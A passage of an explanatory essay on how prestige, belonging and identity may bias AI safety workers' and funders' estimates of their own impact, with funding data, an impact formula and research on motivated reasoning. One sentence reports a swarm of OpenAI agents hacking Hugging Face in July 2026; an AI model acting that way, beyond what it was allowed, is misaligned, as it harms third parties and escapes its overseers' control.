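# Status, identity and motivated reasoning in judging one's own AI safety impact

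## What is being judged when someone judges their own AI safety work?

AI safety is the attempt to keep artificial intelligence from causing grave harm, including human extinction. Much of the technical work concerns alignment, which means making sure an AI system's actions stay consistent with human goals, values and intentions (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). Other technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study what goes on inside neural networks, or design safeguards meant to hold even if a model has bad aims. Governance researchers work on laws, company policies, audits and treaties.

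People who work on AI safety, and the donors who fund them, have to estimate how much good their own work does. They do this when they pick a project, apply for a grant, decide whether to renew one, or consider changing jobs. They seldom get evidence that would show an estimate was wrong, and they have personal reasons to want it to be high. It is hard to tell whether those reasons bias the estimate without first being clear about what it includes.

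### The people and the money

Estimates of how many people work on AI safety depend on what is counted. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimated about 300 in 2022 and now guesses "a few thousand" in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*. It also cites a 2025 count of 1,100, which covered only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) estimated that the AI companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

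Many of these people come from two overlapping communities. The rationalist community grew up around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and others on the website LessWrong, and its members try to reason more accurately and catch their own biases. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) says effective altruism took shape about 15 years ago around the principle of giving money or time to major causes as effectively as possible. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis of the movement's causes, but that global health and development has received much more money for many years.

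The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. For other funders, the best source is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest kept by Manifund, a small grantmaking platform. Its projections for 2026 are about $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI; $200 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors; and $64 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which was built on the investor Jaan Tallinn's money. That fund gave 86% of its 2025 round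 to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

The rows of Manifund's table add up to roughly $1.85 billion for 2026, compared with about $570 million for 2025. Many entries are guesses from public information, some money appears twice, and a few funders have no figure for 2025, so the totals show little more than the order of magnitude.

### Impact and its factors

Impact is the difference a person's work or gift makes to the outcome, compared with what would have happened without it:

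impact = outcome with the work − outcome without the work

Impact can be negative, and it is different from output. If a research group publishes a good paper, and a rival group would have published the same result a month later, the paper's impact is that the result came out a month earlier. Spending is even further removed from impact. Coefficient Giving treats its own dollar totals as a proxy for how many promising opportunities it is finding, and those opportunities have yet to produce anything.

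Suppose a researcher wants to build a tool that detects when an AI model is deceiving the people who oversee it. An estimate of the tool's impact, measured as a change in the probability of catastrophe, needs at least these pieces:

- *P*, the probability of catastrophe if the researcher does nothing
- *F*, the share of that danger the tool would remove if it worked and developers used it
- *S*, the probability that the research succeeds
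- *U*, the probability that developers use the result, given that it succeeds
- *A*, the probability that somebody else would have supplied the same thing in time
- *H*, any probability of catastrophe that the project adds through side effects, for instance by speeding up AI development

The reduction in risk is then *P* × *F* × *S* × *U* × (1 − *A*) − *H*. This example uses 5% for *P*, the median answer in Katja Grace's 2023 survey of AI researchers on the chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. The other values are invented: 1% for *F*, 10% for *S*, 20% for *U* and 70% for *A*. Before subtracting *H*, the reduction is three in a million, which is a lot for one project when the danger is to everyone alive. But if *H* is five in a million, the researcher has made the world slightly more dangerous, even though the tool may work and developers may use it.

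All of the inputs are uncertain. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked reviewers of his report on power-seeking AI for their probability that such AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Their answers ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, according to 80,000 Hours. With the low figure, the example's estimate before side effects falls from three in a million to about one in 80 billion. With the high figure, it rises to about 46 in a million. Informed people who agree on everything about the tool itself can therefore differ by a factor of nearly four million about its worth.

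People also disagree about the odds of success. Most respondents in Grace's survey thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI, and some people in the field think progress is virtually impossible unless all AI development stops. It is easier to observe whether anyone uses the work. Smith (2026) recounts in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that when a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, in July 2026, OpenAI turned for help to Redwood Research, a safety group that Coefficient funds. So at least one company wanted what Redwood could do, but Redwood was one of two main groups OpenAI brought in, and nobody knows how much worse the investigation would have gone with only the other one.

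That last uncertainty concerns *A*, and grantmakers face it too. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker recruiting colleagues argued that when a strong candidate declines an offer, the position often stays empty instead of going to a slightly weaker candidate, and millions of dollars go ungranted for another year. On that view, a new grantmaker's impact is close to the full value of the grants. One commenter, who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was puzzled by this and named five organisations that could each absorb another $10 million immediately. If that is right, the money could be granted without a new hire. Coefficient's side replied that some groups want other funders, some could use more money but not well enough to clear the bar, and some are in a queue that nobody has time to work through. Each answer is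 plausible and implies a different *A*, and the two people who disagreed both know the field well.

Side effects are the easiest factor to leave out. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. 80,000 Hours lists it among the methods for giving AI systems safe goals, and developers use it on most frontier models. But a model that does what people ask is also a better product, and better products attract money for building stronger models. Some companies openly pursue both safety and capabilities. According to Singh, Safe Superintelligence intends to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. How much credit its safety research deserves depends on how one judges its capability advances.

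### Why feedback is poor

In global health, people who overestimate their impact can find out. Delo's *Tehnološka podjetja napovedujejo največji val vlaganj v dobrodelnost*, a Slovenian newspaper report, puts the marginal cost of saving a child from disease or hunger at about $5,000. That cost could rise to $15,000 or more as new donors arrive, because charities fund cheaper measures first, such as mosquito nets before malaria vaccines. Such estimates are possible because child deaths are common enough to count and researchers can compare places that received nets with similar places that did not. The places without nets provide an estimate of the missing half of the definition, the outcome without the work.

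Funders can then rank programmes on a common scale. GiveWell, which recommends health charities, lowered its funding bar in 2026 from eight times a fixed benchmark to six, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026). The scores are still estimates and people dispute the benchmark, but a programme can lose its funding for falling below the bar.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) shows the contrast within a single organisation. It reports better lives for more than 3 billion farm animals, largely through commitments won from corporations. The achievement it reports for AI is that Coefficient "jumpstarted the field" and backed people who went on to do "field-defining work". That may well be true, and it may be the bigger achievement, but it describes the growth of a field and doesn't show how much safer anyone is.

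The first obstacle to anything better is that the harm may never occur. If the century passes without an AI catastrophe, a safety researcher may have helped prevent one, or somebody else may have, or the danger may have been small all along. A catastrophe would not show whether the work helped either, since good work can lower the odds of a disaster that happens anyway. A single event also cannot show whether 5% or 0.5% was the better forecast. Laboratory results arrive sooner, but Singh notes that while testing can reveal failures, it cannot prove that no serious problem remains.

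Results also come from joint effort. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the backers of one research group. If the group finds something useful, its staff, its funders and the company that adopts the finding can all claim some of the credit, and there is no experiment in which one of them is removed to see what changes.

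People judging their own safety work also have to judge whether its effect was good or bad. In 2017 Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit, and in 2021 Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, both laboratories professed a strict focus on safety at the time. Both now compete to build the most capable systems in the world. Early money from safety-minded donors may have made the leading companies more careful than their rivals would have been, or it may have helped start the race those donors feared. A commenter on the Coefficient recruiting post thought the OpenAI grant "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". That judgment is less certain than the commenter suggests, because nobody knows what would have happened if the foundation had kept its money.

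People in AI safety do get some feedback. They learn whether an experiment replicates and whether a company takes up a method. The Coefficient grantmaker also claims to have spent over a decade watching what grants did or didn't achieve, and to have private information from grantees. Such evidence bears mostly on *S* and *U*, and much less on *P*, *A* and *H*, where someone can hold a wrong value for a whole career.

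Haste makes things worse. Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist writer who has three times recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi (2025)) that he put in well over the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied on rules of thumb. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Such speed may be the right choice if powerful AI is only a few years off, but it makes more depend on the judgement of a few people, and the feedback that could correct them comes slowly. The commenter who had evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund concluded from the recruiting post that either a month or two of part-time evaluation is enough to pick good grants, in which case Coefficient could do the same, or it is not, in which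 case the fund does net harm and ought to stop. Even after taking part in the process, the commenter could not tell which was true.

### Motivated reasoning and its neighbours

Motivated reasoning is unintended bias in seeking, weighing or recalling evidence, toward a conclusion the reasoner wants to be true. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, by an alignment researcher who used to study the brain basis of cognitive biases, explains it in terms of reward. Getting the right answer is rewarding, but so is getting an answer that one likes or one's peers like, and the brain mixes its predictions of both kinds of reward. A person's attention can then move away from a threatening thought before they have consciously faced it. The researcher expects the bias to be stronger where direct evidence is scarce, including in alignment theory. This is an extrapolation, because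 the experiments behind it mostly used undergraduates and paid online participants doing simple tasks, often about politics, rather than people judging their own life's work.

Motivated reasoning differs from both lying and ordinary error. Suppose the deception detector succeeds in one trial and fails in the next. A liar knows about the failure and leaves it out of the grant report. An ordinary error, such as a mislabeled column of data, could push the result up or down, and many such errors by many people tend to cancel out. A motivated reasoner spends an afternoon looking for a flaw in the failed trial, finds one, and never thinks to check the successful trial for the same kind of flaw. The resulting report is sincere, and the flaw it describes may be real.

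A selection effect is a skew in a group's opinions that comes from who joins, stays or speaks, and it can arise even when everyone reasons well. If a hundred researchers judge the detector honestly, some will rate it too high and some too low. Those who think well of it are more likely to work on it, so a donor who later asks the team for its opinion will hear from the optimists. An inflated estimate looks much the same from outside whichever of these causes produced it, and several can operate together. Because the factors in an impact estimate are multiplied, small errors in the same direction also compound.

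If people do tend to overestimate their own impact, money and careers can stay for years in work that only appears to help. The Coefficient grantmaker expected a new hire to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* suggests that working on AI risks may be readers' best chance to do good.

Salary is an obvious reason to want a high estimate of one's own impact. Another is status, or prestige, which is the esteem and deference a person receives from a group. In a field this small, people with status sometimes also help decide where the money goes. Manifund lists Yudkowsky, Mowshowitz and the blogger Scott Alexander among the fifteen confirmed evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a new funding scheme that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. Belonging means acceptance in a group, with friendships and a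 social life inside it. Identity investment is how much a person's view of who they are depends on their work being valuable.

These motives need not all push toward optimism about AI. The alignment researcher mentions attachment to a theory or a group, but also pride in being farsighted or "willing to look doom in the face". That pride would favour a high estimate of *P*, and so a high estimate of the value of one's own work. Some effective altruists reject the idea that identity is involved. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works at a Canadian nonprofit, told AFP that theirs is "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". But a movement can be both, since a person can build an identity around living up to certain values. Finding out that years of work did no good would then hurt even more.

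## What do prestige, belonging and identity offer people who do or fund this work?

In *EA jobs provide scarce non-monetary goods*, Milan Griffes proposed that effective-altruist organisations offer their staff more than a salary. They also offer social status, a sense of purpose, the feeling of having nearly as much impact as possible, and membership of an elite group with shared values. Griffes, who had spent two years as a research analyst at GiveWell, was responding to a friend who thought these organisations should cut salaries so that fewer people would compete for each opening. He doubted that this would work, because people would keep applying for the other benefits.

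Griffes labelled the post "hypothesizing", and his evidence is mostly his own experience. He was an entry-level employee at GiveWell, and he was surprised by how people in effective-altruist and rationalist circles treated him when they found out where he worked. He also thought that jobs one step removed from direct work, such as grantmaking and career advice, carried more status. For example, he said more people wanted to work at Open Philanthropy or 80,000 Hours than at New Incentives, a charity that pays Nigerian families to have their infants vaccinated. But altruism alone could produce the same pattern. Someone who only wants to do the most good might accept a low salary, and might prefer grantmaking because a grantmaker influences more money than one charity spends. Most people are probably motivated by both altruism and status, and Griffes's evidence can't separate the two.

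Leila Clark, who used to work in finance, applies a similar idea to all jobs. Her essay describes prestige, meaning, autonomy, good teammates and other things employers offer as "currencies" that can be exchanged for one another only at bad rates. If she is right, a researcher admired by a few hundred people in Berkeley and London can't do much with that admiration elsewhere. One reader of the essay called community prestige "the sweetest currency" and thought effective altruism was well placed to provide it.

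### Prestige

Richard Ngo, who was working in AI safety when he wrote *The career and the community*, says that the people who give out money and career advice in effective altruism work at its organisations. They are older, more experienced in the movement and better connected. He says they encourage others to apply for jobs like theirs, partly because they believe in the work and partly because they don't want to badmouth people in their social circle. The extra applicants make the jobs more selective and so more prestigious, and newcomers assume that so many applicants can't be wrong.

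Ngo warns that many of his claims are unsubstantiated, but he offers himself as an example. During his job search, he was confident that getting into AI safety would be easy, an impression he got mostly from the students around him.

AI safety also has gatekeepers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes two. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, grew roughly twentyfold in three years, and its acceptance rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, requires new members to earn "significant trust" from existing ones, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Both may pick good researchers, but feedback on impact is so poor that the approval of established people has to substitute for it.

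Their approval can also shift a lot of effort at once. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network compute, to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. He called the surge "misguided". Hendrycks leads an organisation with different priorities, so his own standing is at stake in that argument too.

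Jonah Sinick, another former GiveWell analyst, argued that people want money partly because they compare their wealth with that of others. Effective altruists try to quantify and maximise the good they do, so they can compare themselves by that measure too. Many will then want, in part, to do more good than others, and to believe that they already do. This will tempt them to overrate the activities they are capable of and underrate what other people do. Sinick added that they are also apt to steer others towards fields that use their own skills. On this view, a mathematician would tend to overrate alignment theory and a lawyer to overrate treaties.

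The comparison with money also suggests why the temptation might be stronger here, although Sinick didn't make this point. Nobody gets richer by believing they are rich, because a bank records how much money they have. But people in AI safety assess much of their own impact themselves. If a researcher's estimate of their impact goes up and colleagues accept it, so does their status.

Sinick's post is an argument without measurements or examples, so readers have nothing to check. He left out examples because he feared they would set the movement's factions against each other, and he asked commenters not to supply any. The mathematician may also have gone into alignment theory because they already thought it was the most important problem, which would be a selection effect and wouldn't involve a desire for status.

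If a group admires people who doubt their own impact, the wish for status should push its members' estimates down. Sinick encouraged effective altruists to take pride in such doubt, and they do sometimes reward it. When Denise Melchin published *My mistakes on the path to impact* in 2020, an account of how she had damaged her own career prospects, at least 161 people upvoted it. But Melchin confessed to poor career choices, and she had already found a job she liked outside the movement. A research director would have much more to lose by announcing that five years of the team's papers had made no difference. The director would lose standing with the people whose respect they had worked for, and might also find it harder to hire and raise money.

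Applicants will probably defer to whoever controls the money, whether or not the last round of grants did any good, so a grantmaker may not lose much prestige over one failed grant. They would lose far more by concluding that the whole field has little use for the money, because their own role would no longer be needed. Private donors depend less on a job title, though they may get satisfaction from the act of giving.

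People would not necessarily do more good if status played no part. Sinick himself thought that harnessing the wish for status could have "profound positive impacts". Prestige can attract talented people to a neglected problem before there is much money in it, and it can shift quickly when the arguments change. Ngo's example is earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. When it turned out to be less useful than most people had thought, it became uncool, even though no leading figure had disparaged it. Ngo says effective altruism's greatest strength is its ability to coordinate, but he also warns against herd behaviour. Whether prestige helps depends on whether the people who confer it are right about which work is useful.

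### Belonging

Belonging comes from friends, partners, housemates and colleagues. Griffes thought that a job at an effective-altruist organisation was the nearest thing to a "royal road" into that community and, to a lesser extent, into the rationalist one. If he is right, one job can bring both prestige and friends.

About 2,200 people took part in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 61.6% felt part of the effective altruism community, and 63.3% agreed that it helped them have more impact. Feeling part of a community could mean anything from reading a newsletter to sharing a house, and Rethink Priorities suspected that respondents interpreted the phrase in many ways.

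Respondents to the 2019 edition of the survey answered a more concrete question about how many effective altruists they knew well enough to ask for a personal favour. Of the 1,580 people who answered, 26% knew none, 25% knew one or two, and 18% knew more than ten. So for about half of them, leaving the movement would have put at most two such relationships at risk. The 18% would have put more than ten at risk, and they probably include many of the people who run organisations and make grants.

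Among respondents who knew more than ten effective altruists well, 72% also knew someone who had disengaged, compared with 27% of all respondents. This is partly because people with more acquaintances have more chances to know someone who left. Still, leaving is familiar in the most closely connected part of the movement.

When asked in the 2020 survey what had most helped them have a positive impact, 38.7% of respondents chose personal contacts, more than chose any website, book or podcast. Personal contacts were also the most common answer, at 13.2%, to the question of what had harmed their involvement. Highly engaged respondents were more likely to choose personal contacts on both questions. In the 2024 edition, 42.3% named personal contact as a main help to their impact. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that this edition had roughly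 1,850 respondents.

These percentages show how much people value their friends in the movement. They are weaker evidence that those friends increased anyone's impact, because respondents were judging their own impact. Rethink Priorities also notes that people who had disengaged were less likely to answer, so the results may miss those the community put off most.

The surveys cover effective altruists in general, many of whom work on poverty or animal welfare. AI safety may be more tightly knit, but the evidence for that is mostly journalism. According to Transformer, it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without a handful of close friends, coworkers and lovers in their own office or at a leading AI company. Transformer also reports that some researchers in effective-altruist and rationalist circles live with, date and spend time online with only people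 from those circles, but it doesn't say how many. It discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it has its own tie to the network it describes.

Work and friendship overlap in organisations too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, has a founder and several researchers who came from the companies that build them. It has also hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. A tight network can help a small field move fast. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for his research team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows. Academics also tend to date each other, as Transformer notes, but in AI safety a person's friends may include the people who fund their work and the people whose models they test.

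*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an academic study by Ahmed and colleagues, looks at how the network and the research support each other. It argues that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It examines four places where this happens: web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. The introduction follows an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads the community's books and forums, chooses a career to reduce risks from AI, and later reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings. At each step the student gets information and company from the same source. The study aims for what it calls "rich analytical description", which can show how the parts of such a life connect but not how many people live this way.

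A researcher can conclude that their work does little without losing friends. They might give up on a tool for detecting deception and start another project at the same workplace, and colleagues may respect their honesty. Someone who decides that AI poses little danger, or that the whole approach is mistaken, is more likely to lose friends because they now disagree with everyone around them. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, wrote that people whose whole support structure is within effective altruism will probably find it harder to think independently about its ideas. She advised keeping friends, hobbies and other sources of meaning outside it.

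Joe Carlsmith considered a similar risk before he left Open Philanthropy after nearly seven years and joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of Claude, its AI model. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he says he isn't sure the move is right, and is less sure than he would like to be that Anthropic does more good than harm. He worries that the company could become an echo chamber and change his views directly, because people are "quite epistemically permeable". He also mentions the concern that gathering so much safety talent in one company encourages groupthink and "bad status dynamics", and accepts that his move adds to this concentration.

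Carlsmith planned to stay in touch with people who hold other views, and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see his shares lose value. But he wouldn't commit in advance to distrusting whatever he came to believe there. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* reasonably asked why he was taking shares when his work might one day lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith can decline shares, but he can hardly avoid having colleagues. His essay is good evidence that a careful person in this field expects such pressures. He wrote it before starting the job, so it can't show whether they changed his mind.

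Belonging also helps people do difficult things. *Community builders should focus more on supporting friendships within their group* points out that some people go back to university or give up a secure, respectable career to do more good, and that friends can support them through it. The post also says that people can feel treated as a resource when someone who isn't a friend urges them to change careers. This suggests that people would find it easier to leave a project that isn't helping if their friends' affection didn't depend on the work.

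### Identity

How much people invest their identity in their work depends on their own beliefs about it as well as on praise from others. For Griffes, working at effective-altruist organisations helped settle questions about the purpose of life, "at least at first", by giving him the goal of helping as many people as possible with limited resources. He thought the jobs also reassured people that they were doing the best they could, more so in grantmaking and career advising than in more direct work.

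This reward is easy to lose if it depends on doing close to the most good possible. Suppose a researcher finds that their project does a fair amount of good, but half as much as another they could have joined. The job is still worthwhile by ordinary standards, but the researcher can no longer believe they are doing the best they can. Similarly, Ngo dislikes descriptions of effective altruism as doing the "utmost" good because he thinks people become unhappy when they judge themselves by how far they fall short of perfection, especially in a group of unusually scrupulous people.

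People also have more at stake when they keep in mind what else the money could have done. Carlsmith recalls a dinner at which colleagues in global health discussed a grant that would determine whether children lived or died. It reminded him of the stakes of his own work, and of "where every dollar that went to my work wasn't going". This honesty is admirable, but it probably makes it harder to conclude that one's work does little, because that would mean accepting that the money might have saved lives elsewhere.

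Melchin's account shows how hard it can be to face such a thought. She came across effective altruism in 2012, shortly before starting a mathematics degree in Germany, and spent years volunteering for it. She stopped trying to get good grades because she expected to work at one of its organisations. In 2018 she applied for about seven research and grantmaking roles and reached the last stage four times. She came closest with a three-month trial at Open Philanthropy, which turned out to be unable to provide a visa. She started a regular job in January 2020, as a data analyst in the British civil service, almost three years after finishing her degree.

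People were extremely positive about her when she joined, and she says she trusted them too much. When an organisation's leader told her that she could work there, she took it literally. She treated "the EA community" as the authority on what she should do, and she heard from it that she should not trust her own judgement. She had left herself "no line of retreat", and the thought that she might never get a job in the movement was "too horrifying to seriously contemplate" because it would have meant that her years of investment had been in vain.

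Melchin warns that her analysis is probably somewhat misguided and incomplete. She was also judging her job prospects rather than the impact of finished work, and little of her story concerns AI. She took a long time to give up even though her applications were being rejected. An AI safety researcher who needs to abandon a project may never get a signal as clear as a rejection.

Toner describes something similar among people who did get in. She knows at least a handful of capable people who became infatuated with effective altruism, rebuilt their lives around it, began to doubt it, and then distanced themselves. The doubt was more painful for those who had rebuilt more of their lives. One friend felt unable to think for themselves about key questions, because so much of their career, friendships and motivation depended on believing the movement's doctrines. Others had to consider that they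 might have wasted years, and that friends and former heroes might be misguided or even doing harm.

Toner calls herself "quasi-disillusioned". She thinks she went through these stages fairly quickly and early, which left her with enough distance to stay involved while thinking more freely. Readers can't test this favourable judgement of her own independence. More usefully, she observes that people who leave after years of effort often have serious criticisms but seldom have the energy to write them down. Published accounts therefore come disproportionately from people who stayed close enough to want to write one. These accounts might understate how painful leaving can be, or overstate it if people who left easily saw nothing worth reporting.

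Identity can also make someone better at the work. Ngo thinks people who love their field, and "live it and breathe it", will do much better than people who value it only as a means to an end. He would encourage most people to move into AI safety only if they find AI, AI safety or building things fascinating, or think they could. Such people may rate their impact highly because they want it to be high, but they may also be correct, since caring so much makes them more productive. A less attached colleague could find it easier to admit that a project has failed, but might also give up on it too soon.

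## How could these rewards distort an estimate of impact, and in which direction?

In the 1990s, a consultant for a startup developing a medical device published an analysis of whether the device was worth its cost. The company never pressed for a particular answer, and the contract let the consultant publish without showing the company the paper first. But the company paid well and provided good meals and trips to nice places. About ten years after the work ended, the consultant reread the paper and saw that nearly every choice in it slightly favoured the device. The paper's base case was closer to a best case. The consultant had sincerely believed the work was objective, and the peer reviewers had missed the bias because each estimate was reasonable on its own.

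The consultant told this story in a comment on a blog post about conflicts of interest in science. It has no figures, and hindsight may have made the old paper look worse than it was. But it describes a long piece of professional work with dozens of small decisions, while most experiments on motivated reasoning involve a few minutes of thought about a single question. Estimating one's own impact on AI safety involves at least as many decisions, and prestige, friendship and identity could influence them as the meals and trips did in the consultant's case.

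### From a wish to a conclusion

*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, a 2026 essay by the alignment researcher Seth Herd, collects experimental evidence on how people select, evaluate and remember evidence. The effect sizes below are Herd's summaries of other people's studies.

The bias is large when people choose what to look at. Herd cites a 2009 meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues, in which the odds of choosing material that agreed with one's view were 1.92 times the odds of choosing material that didn't. Someone picking one of two articles would pick the one that agreed with their view about two times in three. The team behind a tool for detecting deception in AI models might show the same bias by interviewing the developers who adopted the tool but not those who dropped it.

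When people judge what they have found, they rate agreeable evidence roughly 8% to 16% higher. This figure is Herd's own conversion from a meta-analysis of political bias, and it is equivalent to rating a study 4 instead of 3.5 on a seven-point scale. The bias can be much larger. In a 2006 experiment, Taber and Lodge gave participants plenty of time and told them to be objective and set their feelings aside, yet those with the strongest opinions and the most knowledge showed a bias of 30% to 40%. They spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments they disliked and used most of the extra thinking to attack them. A researcher who remembers agonising over a critic's objection may therefore have treated it less fairly than one who read it quickly.

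The evidence on memory is weaker. Some studies find that people recall arguments they agree with about 10% better, some find no difference, and a few find the reverse. But these experiments prompt people to recall arguments they saw earlier, whereas a researcher deciding whether to continue a project relies on whatever comes to mind. Herd suspects that people sometimes remember the most irritating objections to their views instead of the best ones, which would make their critics seem easy to answer.

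The last step is deciding when to stop looking for evidence. People stop once they like the answer and keep looking if they don't, errors Yudkowsky called motivated stopping and motivated continuation. Herd thinks this is a major factor on complex topics but gives no effect size. To see how strong it could be, suppose a worthless tool passes a noisy test half the time. If its developers stop after a pass but find some reason to rerun the test after a failure, up to three attempts, they will end with a pass 87.5% of the time. Even if they run every test honestly, they could mislead themselves unless they also count the failures.

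Many of these results could occur without motivated reasoning. Someone who has studied a method for five years has grounds to doubt a single bad result. Herd cites a proof by Little (2025) that researchers can't tell a motivated person from an unmotivated one with different prior beliefs if they don't measure those beliefs and only guess people's motives from something like party membership.

A few experiments avoid this problem. Dawson and colleagues (2002) asked participants to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Normally only about 15% looked for disconfirming evidence correctly, but about half did when the rule implied that they might die early or confirmed an unflattering stereotype about them. Participants evidently knew how to look for counterevidence and did it more often when they wanted to find some. Celniker and Ditto (2024) measured prior beliefs separately from preferences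 and found that each affected how people rated a study's methods. From these and a few similar studies, Herd concludes that motivation probably causes a good part of the bias, but not all of it.

Knowledge, intelligence and skill don't usually reduce motivated reasoning, since they help people defend a conclusion as well as correct it. An earlier finding that knowledge and mathematical skill make the bias worse has not replicated, according to Herd. Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that expert intuition becomes reliable where the environment is regular and experts get plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback, as they do in chess and firefighting. A veteran AI safety researcher might therefore have good intuitions about whether an experiment will work, but they have had no such feedback on whether it will lower the chance of a catastrophe.

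### Small errors that multiply

Even a 10% bias can matter, because an impact estimate multiplies several quantities and the bias can affect all of them. The earlier estimate for the deception detector multiplied five quantities, before accounting for side effects. A donor would add a sixth, the probability that the project would not have gone ahead without the gift.

If someone estimates their impact by multiplying six factors and raises each by 10%, the result is about 1.8 times the honest figure. At 15% each, it is about 2.3 times. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured how much AI safety researchers bias their inputs. Errors in random directions distort the estimate much less. If three of the factors are 10% too high and three are 10% too low, the product is only 3% too low.

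This inflation can also make a harmful project look beneficial. In the earlier example, the tool reduced the probability of catastrophe by three in a million, but its side effects added five in a million. Suppose the researcher raises each of the five factors by 15%. The chance of success goes from 10% to 11.5%, the chance of adoption from 20% to 23%, and the chance that somebody else would have built the tool falls from 70% to 65.5%. Each change is too small for a reviewer to object to. Together they double the estimated benefit to six in a million, so the project seems to do more good than harm, even though the researcher estimated the side effects correctly.

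Researchers may also shade the factors that nobody can check by more than 10% or 15%. A researcher who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, where a neutral person would have used 5%, has quadrupled the impact estimate through that factor alone. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed so widely that the researcher can easily find respected people who agree with the higher figure.

Herd tried to estimate the total effect of bias on confidence. He starts with a belief that deserves 50% confidence and supposes that bias inflates the evidence for it when people choose how to frame the question and when they select, evaluate and remember evidence. He counts each effect twice, because people also absorb the biases of those they trust. By his estimate, a typical participant in the experiments ends up 86% confident, a scientist who reads both sides but is attached to a particular framing ends up at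 69%, and a very careful person at 58%.

Herd stresses how rough these numbers are, and much of the effect comes from inputs he had to guess. He found no usable measurements for framing and calls his value for it a wild guess. The doubling for social influence is mostly a guess too. Without those two inputs, the scientist's 69% drops to about 56%, which reflects a modest bias in how one person handles evidence. The total is large only if framing and trusted colleagues add a lot to that bias. They might do so in a small field where people read and fund each other's work, but nobody has measured how much they add.

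### Optimism without bias

A selection effect can also inflate a group's estimates. Suppose a line of safety research has a true value of zero, and a thousand people assess it. Their estimates are unbiased but noisy, following a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If only people whose estimate is above 1 enter the field, about 159 will enter, and their average estimate will be about 1.5.

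The error is larger when people need a higher estimate to join the field. If they join only when their estimate is above 2, about 23 of the thousand join, and they overrate the work by about 2.4 on average. The error is smaller when the work is better. If the true value were 1 and the original threshold applied, half the people would join, and their average estimate would be 1.8, which is 0.8 too high. The enthusiasm of people doing the work is therefore poor evidence that it is useful, particularly when few others chose to do it.

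A cryptocurrency trader noticed the same thing in his own industry. Nearly all the startups entering it had plans that made sense only if bitcoin had a good enough chance of rising more than fivefold. Their founders would therefore be unusually optimistic about bitcoin, even if the public as a whole had judged it fairly.

A perfectly rational recruit could correct for this selection effect by asking why most people who looked at the problem chose other work, and lowering their own estimate. But they would need to know how many people looked, and those who turn a field down seldom publish their reasons. Selection makes recruits optimistic from the first day, whereas motivated reasoning should make them more optimistic over time, as they gain friends, a reputation and a record of public statements to defend.

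### Arguing for one's own side

Researchers could separate the two causes by assigning people to positions at random and checking whether their beliefs followed. Competitive debates already assign positions this way. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The organisers announced a motion, assigned each team to argue for or against it, and gave the debaters 15 minutes to prepare without researching the topic. Just before the debate, the debaters answered questions about relevant facts, with a cash prize for accuracy. For a motion on freedom of movement in the European Union, for instance, they estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area.

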